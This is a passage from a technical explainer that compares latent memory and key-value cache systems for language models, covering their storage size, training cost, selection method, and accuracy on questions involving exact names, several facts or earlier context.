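The model then received the right passage for each SQuAD question in one of three forms. It answered 93% of the questions correctly from the original text, 76% from text reconstructed from the vectors, and 32% from the vectors themselves. Much of the information was evidently in the vectors, since another version of the same model could recover it, but the answering model couldn't use much of it in that form.

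That may be why MemOnce trains projections that turn its stored vectors into keys and values before the model reads them. Zhang and colleagues supplied the relevant passages, so these results don't measure recall over a distance.

### Comparing what they store and how they search

Latent memories and key-value caches have become hard to tell apart. Each merged entry in DeepSeek's cache represents several tokens, as a memory token does, and MemOnce turns its memory tokens into keys and values. The models in this table differ greatly in size, so their storage figures are only roughly comparable.

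| System | Storage | Training | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| M+ | 128 KiB per token of text | Several weeks, including the retriever | 2,560 vectors in each layer |
| MemOnce | 640 bytes per token of text | Adapter, search and projections | 64 chunks, once per question |
| Memorilla | One vector per document chunk | Memory module only | Weighted reading of all vectors, once per question |
| Ryu and colleagues' store | 36 KiB per saved fact | None, but each fact needs its own optimization | Up to 24 facts, once per question |
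| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes per token of text | Part of training the whole model | 512 entries for each generated token, shared by some layers |

The practical difference is mostly in training. DeepSeek's selection is built into the model, so users get it without extra work. MemOnce and Memorilla can be added to an already trained model without changing its weights.

### Questions that selection gets wrong

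Exact names and numbers remain difficult for latent memories. Searching the original text worked better in Memorilla's results on "who" and "which" questions and in MemOnce's on LongMemEval. On FactKG, only Memorilla answered 15.9% of the questions correctly, and only text search answered another 10.0%, so Fallahpour and colleagues propose combining the two. DeepSeek's merged entries could also lose details of a long code, but the MRCR score is too general to show whether they do.

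Questions that need several facts are harder because the search has to find all of them. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, accuracy on long books fell from 87% with one fact to 34% with two. Memorilla seems more robust. On FactKG, its accuracy stayed between 80% and 89% as the number of facts in a claim rose from one to four, while text search fell from 79% to 52%. Part of that gap arises because text search could return only 50 chunks, and most claims had more than that.

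The timing of the search may also matter. Suppose someone asks where the captain of the *Erebus* was born. The passage about the captain's birthplace may not mention the ship, so a search based on the question alone could miss it. An indexer that searches again for every token can use the captain's name once the model has written it. MemOnce searches once and keeps the same 64 chunks for the whole answer. It still did well on HotpotQA, perhaps because 64 chunks can include passages that match the question only loosely.

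A sentence such as "she sold it" makes sense only with earlier text. Ryu and colleagues save each sentence separately, so their store is especially likely to lose that context. When MemOnce writes a chunk, it has access to at most about the previous 8,000 tokens, which is far more than M+ has but may not reach back to the chapter that introduced her. A DeepSeek model can search the whole preceding text for each token it reads, so the cache entry for "she" can include her name when it is first written, if the indexer finds it.
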